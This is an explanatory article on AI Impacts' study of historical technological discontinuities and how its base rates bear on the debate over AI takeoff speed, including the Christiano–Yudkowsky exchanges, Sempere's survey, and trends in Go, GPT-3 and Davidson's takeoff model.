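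The project's own account still contains some mistakes. For example, Grace's summary puts the altitude record before the Paris Gun at around one mile, while the data behind the 227-year figure put it at 17 kilometres, or more than ten miles. Grace argued that small ambiguities often don't matter when the question is about very large effects. The expectation that the list would gain or lose at most three entries was about correcting mistakes of this kind. But using exponentials throughout would remove five events from the list even if no records were corrected.

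## Using the results in arguments about AI takeoff speed

Takeoff speed is how fast AI goes from roughly human-level ability, or a modest economic effect, to far greater ability or effect. People who argue about it can use AI Impacts' results as base rates, which are starting estimates drawn from how often something happened in past cases. The project offers several, ranging from 0.02% to 32%, because they measure different things.

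### Which base rate to use

AI Impacts found a large robust discontinuity in 12 of its 38 trends, or 32%. This share is an estimate of how likely a metric is to have such a jump at some point in the period studied, which was sometimes thousands of years. To estimate the chance in any one year, AI Impacts divided the number of jumps in each trend by the trend's length in years and averaged the results, which gave about 0.1%. At that rate, a metric has about a 3% chance of a jump in thirty years. Dividing the total number of jumps by the total number of years gives only about 0.02%, because a few trends begin with thousands of years of poor data.

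On average, 1.4% of the new data points in a trend were large robust discontinuities, so the next record has a 1.4% chance of being one. Those few records were so large that they supplied 14% of all progress. Grace treats the 14% as the chance that a given level of progress arrives in a large robust jump, which makes it the most relevant figure for AGI. If human-level ability is an arbitrary point on a scale of AI performance, we want to know whether AI will pass that point gradually or in a jump. For example, engineers passed the 3,000-foot mark for bridge spans in a jump with the George Washington Bridge.

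Because AI Impacts went looking for jumps, it regards all these figures as at best a loose upper bound for similar technologies. The figures could also be too low, because the researchers studied some trends for only short periods and poor records can hide a jump. The 32% also depends on how one divides technology into trends. Three of the 12 trends with a large robust jump measure the height of structures, and two measure the size of ships. If one counts case studies instead of trends, the share with such a jump is 43% (nine of 21).

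In 2020 Sempere tried to avoid this selection problem by taking fifty technologies from a Wikipedia list, whose editors were probably not thinking about discontinuities. After reading briefly about each technology, Sempere judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably had none. Twelve of the discontinuities seemed big, which is 24% of the fifty technologies. Sempere guessed that a third of those twelve would meet AI Impacts' standard for large and robust, which would be four technologies, or 8%.

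Sempere acknowledged that someone interested in discontinuities might see too many of them. One of AI Impacts' investigators compared Sempere's list with AI Impacts' own and found eight technologies on both. Sempere had rated seven of the eight as plausibly big jumps, while AI Impacts had found discontinuities in three, all large and robust. Three out of seven or eight is close to the one-third Sempere had guessed, though the sample is tiny.

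The investigator also pointed out that Sempere's list mixes broad fields, such as robotics, with narrow products, such as condoms. A broad field includes many technologies, so it may well contain a jump even if jumps are rare. Sempere checked and found big jumps in 24% of the broad categories and 24% of the narrow ones. Other readers disputed individual cases, such as the transistor. Sempere had counted it partly because of one type, the MOSFET, but early MOSFETs were slower and less reliable than the existing type, and the growth of computing power per dollar hardly changed when they appeared.

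### From the base rate to AGI

AI Impacts' earlier page on the likelihood of a jump around AGI relied heavily on the base rate of discontinuities, which AI Impacts called "extremely low". At the time, it had verified about five discontinuities of more than ten years' progress. It found none of the arguments for a large jump from AGI convincing, but considered the question open.

One argument for a sudden jump in AI progress was that intelligence might be simple enough to discover in one or two huge advances. AI Impacts replied that people have invented many simple things, and jumps are still rare. Another argument was that once one AGI exists, its developers could quickly run many copies. But people can copy any software, and a new program usually replaces one that is only slightly worse.

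A third argument is that, because AI's skills are uneven, a system good enough at every part of a job to replace a human may already be far better than humans at some parts. AI Impacts answered that the same should happen whenever one kind of process replaces another. Such replacements are common, so if large jumps are rare, replacement can't often cause them. It added that people can usually work alongside a new technology before it can replace them.

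These replies are weaker if jumps are fairly common. In 2020 Grace concluded that they were more common than she had thought, "though still not that common". She had taken the difficulty of finding examples as evidence that few existed, but the project later received better suggestions and also found many jumps where nobody had been looking. Its more systematic methods picked up others that don't look remarkable on a graph, though Grace was less sure how much those matter.

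Two of the ten large robust events, the 1919 flight and the first ICBM, also fit the argument from uneven skills, since the new technology was already much faster when it replaced the old one. But the point about working alongside humans counts against the analogy, because an AI system that can do half of a job may still be useful, whereas an aeroplane that can fly only halfway across an ocean is no use for crossing it.

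### The argument between Christiano and Yudkowsky

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made an influential case for a slow takeoff in a 2018 essay. By "slow" he meant that the world economy would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. That would still be far faster than today's growth. He later gave about a 30% chance to a fast takeoff, in which the one-year doubling comes first.

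Christiano argued that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, someone will build a slightly worse one that has nearly as much effect. He thought history supported this, since worse versions nearly always precede an important technology. Nuclear weapons were the best counterexample, but there were specific reasons to expect a jump from them, and Christiano saw no equally strong reasons to expect one from AI.

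In written exchanges with Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2021, Christiano put more weight on how much effort goes into improving a technology. He argued that a new invention usually starts as a weak prototype with little practical effect and few people working on it. By the time it matters to the economy, a whole industry is trying to improve it and has already found the easy gains, so nobody is likely to get far ahead in one step. On this view, AI has already had its equivalent of the Wright brothers' first flight and is now a growing industry.

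Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI is likely to be catastrophic, thought bridge lengths had nothing to do with AI takeoff speed. He argued that the Wright brothers built a machine that flew when earlier ones did not, and that someone studying the history of travel would not have learned much about when that would happen. Rob Bensinger, another participant, asked why such history should matter. He argued that an undiscovered algorithm that can do science as well as a human on modest hardware either exists or doesn't, regardless of past growth in ship size.

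Carl Shulman, who also took part, replied that the history is evidence about how discoveries are distributed. If thousands of people work on a technology and their progress is mostly smooth, large advances probably don't often depend on a single idea. Shulman thought AI could still accelerate dramatically by helping to improve itself. But a huge algorithmic leap at the same time would be a second unlikely event, so forecasters should give it a lower probability.

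Yudkowsky's main counterexample was human evolution. Chimpanzees have brains much like ours, but they have not done a tenth of what humans have in science or engineering. Christiano answered that evolution was not selecting for scientific ability, whereas AI developers select for usefulness and would notice useful abilities earlier. Yudkowsky thought the example still showed that a small change in design can produce a very wide range of new abilities, whatever the process selects for.

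Yudkowsky also compared self-improving AI to a nuclear chain reaction. If each neutron in a pile of uranium leads on average to 0.999 more, the reaction dies out, but at 1.001 it keeps growing. AI might have a similar threshold. Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, pointed out that this is a different jump from the seven-thousand-year discontinuity in AI Impacts' data. The analogy is about one pile of uranium going from inert to extremely reactive. The discontinuity was in explosives, and it came from moving from chemical to nuclear energy, with no energy source of intermediate strength. Grace saw no obvious equivalent of that gap in AI.

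The need for a critical mass explains very little of the jump in explosives. Physicists discovered fission in 1938, less than seven years before the first nuclear explosion. Even if bombs had become steadily more powerful throughout that period, each year would have brought about a thousand years of progress at the earlier rate. The chain-reaction analogy may still suit self-improving AI, but the record of explosives doesn't support it.

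Rohin Shah, another AI alignment researcher, accepted Sempere's 24% as a reasonable estimate of the chance that a field will have a big jump at some point. But he thought a jump just as AI reaches human level was much less likely, at under 5% before allowing for the possibility that his reasoning was wrong. His reasons were that this is only one moment in the history of AI, that people have already worked on AI for about sixty years, and that nobody can point to a likely cause of a jump, whereas physicists could for nuclear energy. The jump would also be far bigger than most of those on Sempere's list.

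### Are jumps rarer where people try harder?

If Christiano's claim about effort is right, discontinuities should be rarer in the metrics people care about most. AI Impacts sorted its metrics into categories that allow a rough test of this. A "feature" is a desirable quality that isn't the main point of the activity, such as the size of a ship. A "performance proxy" comes close to measuring the main point, such as the amount of cotton a worker can gin in a day. AI Impacts also separated products from technical measurements such as light intensity. The counts below include non-robust discontinuities.

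| Type of metric | Trends | Discontinuities per trend | Large discontinuities per trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product feature | 16 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Technical feature | 8 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Product performance proxy | 6 | 0.3 | 0 |
| All other types | 8 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

Product features averaged 4.6 discontinuities per trend, and the other 22 metrics averaged 0.7. Christiano's claim predicts this pattern, and some individual cases fit it too. Grace suspects that the Paris Gun's altitude had been achievable for some time but wasn't worth the trouble until the German army wanted to frighten Parisians. There was never enough demand to fill the Great Eastern.

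The comparison between product features and performance trends is weaker than it looks, because at least half of the 73 discontinuities in product features come from two groups of overlapping trends. Four trends in the height of structures had between five and eight discontinuities each, and two trends in Royal Navy ships had 17 between them. There were also only six performance trends, and for some of them the researchers had too little data to find most kinds of discontinuity.

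AI Impacts also didn't measure how much effort went into improving each feature. That effort can be large, as the competition between Atlantic liners shows, and a sudden increase in it can itself cause a jump. The Manhattan Project, which built the first nuclear weapons, cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, presumably far more than anyone had spent on explosives research before. Grace listed the effect of effort as a question for later work. The data are therefore mild evidence for Christiano's view, and they are more informative about steady competition than about a sudden surge of spending.

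### Why years may be the wrong unit

Measuring jumps in years makes them harder to find in fast-moving fields. If a metric doubles every $d$ months, a record ten years ahead of the trend must exceed it by a factor of

$$2^{120/d}$$

If a metric doubles every seven months, a result must be about 145,000 times the trend value to be ten years ahead. A record 1,000 times above the trend would be less than six years ahead, so AI Impacts would not count it. To be a century ahead, a result would have to exceed the trend by a factor with 52 digits. By contrast, a bridge built in 1931 would have been ten years ahead if it were only 12% longer than the exponential trend predicted.

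A commenter on Sempere's survey imagined a government secretly spending a trillion dollars on an AI project in 2020, when the largest known projects cost about $100 million. At the rate the computing used in AI was then growing, this 10,000-fold increase would have been slightly less than four years ahead of the trend, so even a jump this extreme would not have counted as a discontinuity. The commenter took this as a reason to think a discontinuity in AI investment was unlikely.

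The choice of unit could also affect the historical results. Grace found that most discontinuities came after 1800, but that their rate had not obviously increased since then. Seven of the nine robust events since 1900 had happened by 1960. Jumps may in fact be no more common than before, or faster progress may have made a ten-year lead harder to achieve. One reader of Grace's summary suggested measuring jumps against the general pace of technological progress instead of in calendar years, and suspected that more recent advances would then qualify.

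### Changes in the rate of progress

A metric can also depart from its trend by starting to improve faster. Grace found that the growth rate changed fairly sharply in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. After the Fairey Delta 2 flew in 1956, airspeed records rose by 129 miles per hour a year, compared with 16 before. The record temperature for superconductors had been rising by 0.41 kelvin a year, and the rate increased to 5.7 with YBa2Cu3O7. Light intensity grew by about half a percent a year until the 1940s and then by an average of 90% a year for 65 years.

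Grace concluded that a discontinuity may be a warning of more fast progress, but described this as a quick observation that needed checking. Some overlap between discontinuities and faster progress is expected, because when progress speeds up, the first record on the new path is likely to be above the old trend. AI Impacts' *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* describes a related pattern, also without a rigorous test, in which the first version of a technology almost always has very little practical value and then improves very quickly.

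A count of discontinuities can miss a sharp rise in the rate of progress, as it does for land speed records. Around the time jet-propelled cars arrived, the rate of progress rose from 1.8 miles per hour a year to 164. The new records came so close together that none was ten years ahead of a straight line through the whole history. A forecast based on the old rate would still have been far too low within a few years.

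The best-known argument for a fast AI takeoff predicts a change in the growth rate. If AI helps to design better AI, each improvement may come only a little sooner than the last. AI Impacts acknowledged that this would not strictly be a discontinuity, but said that fast enough growth would look much like one to us.

### Trends in AI itself

Neither of the project's two AI metrics jumped ten years ahead of its trend. In chess ratings from 1984 to 2018, the most noticeable jump came around 2007 or 2008 and was four or five years ahead of the trend. In image recognition, AlexNet, the neural network that won an annual competition in 2012, was a few years ahead, but that trend was based on only two years of earlier results.

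Go, which is not among the 38 trends, came closer. In the 2021 exchanges, Christiano estimated that Go programs had been improving by about 200 points a year on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against one another. By 2017 DeepMind had a program about 3,200 points above the best of 2012. At the earlier rate, that gain would have taken 16 years instead of five, so the program was 11 years ahead of the trend. Christiano reduced this to about ten years after allowing for extra computing power and inflated ratings, which would put it on the border of a moderate discontinuity. He attributed the leap to a large company taking on a problem that had received very little investment. Yudkowsky thought it showed that adding a few new ideas to existing methods could break a trend.

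People also disagreed about GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. It had ten times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) as the largest model of a few months earlier, but it predicted text about as accurately as researchers expected for its size. One commenter argued that a jump in any strategically important ability would matter, even if accuracy at predicting text had not jumped. That is a reasonable concern about risk, but it makes base rates harder to apply, because checking more abilities makes it more likely that at least one will show a jump.

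Measures of general AI ability have a short history. A series that began with GPT-2 in 2019 would be only seven years old in 2026. If it had grown at a steady exponential rate, a ten-year discontinuity would require a larger proportional gain in one step than the whole series had made so far. Grace's test for robustness could still work, because frequent, regular records might establish a clear trend within a few years. A new model could then clearly depart from that trend but be too few years ahead of it for AI Impacts to count it as a discontinuity.

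Progress without a jump could also be very fast. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares the progress in researcher Tom Davidson's model to the face of Mount Everest, which nobody would want to ski down even though each point is only slightly higher or lower than the next. The model predicts that AI will take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of all jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them, and that significantly superhuman AI will follow within another year.
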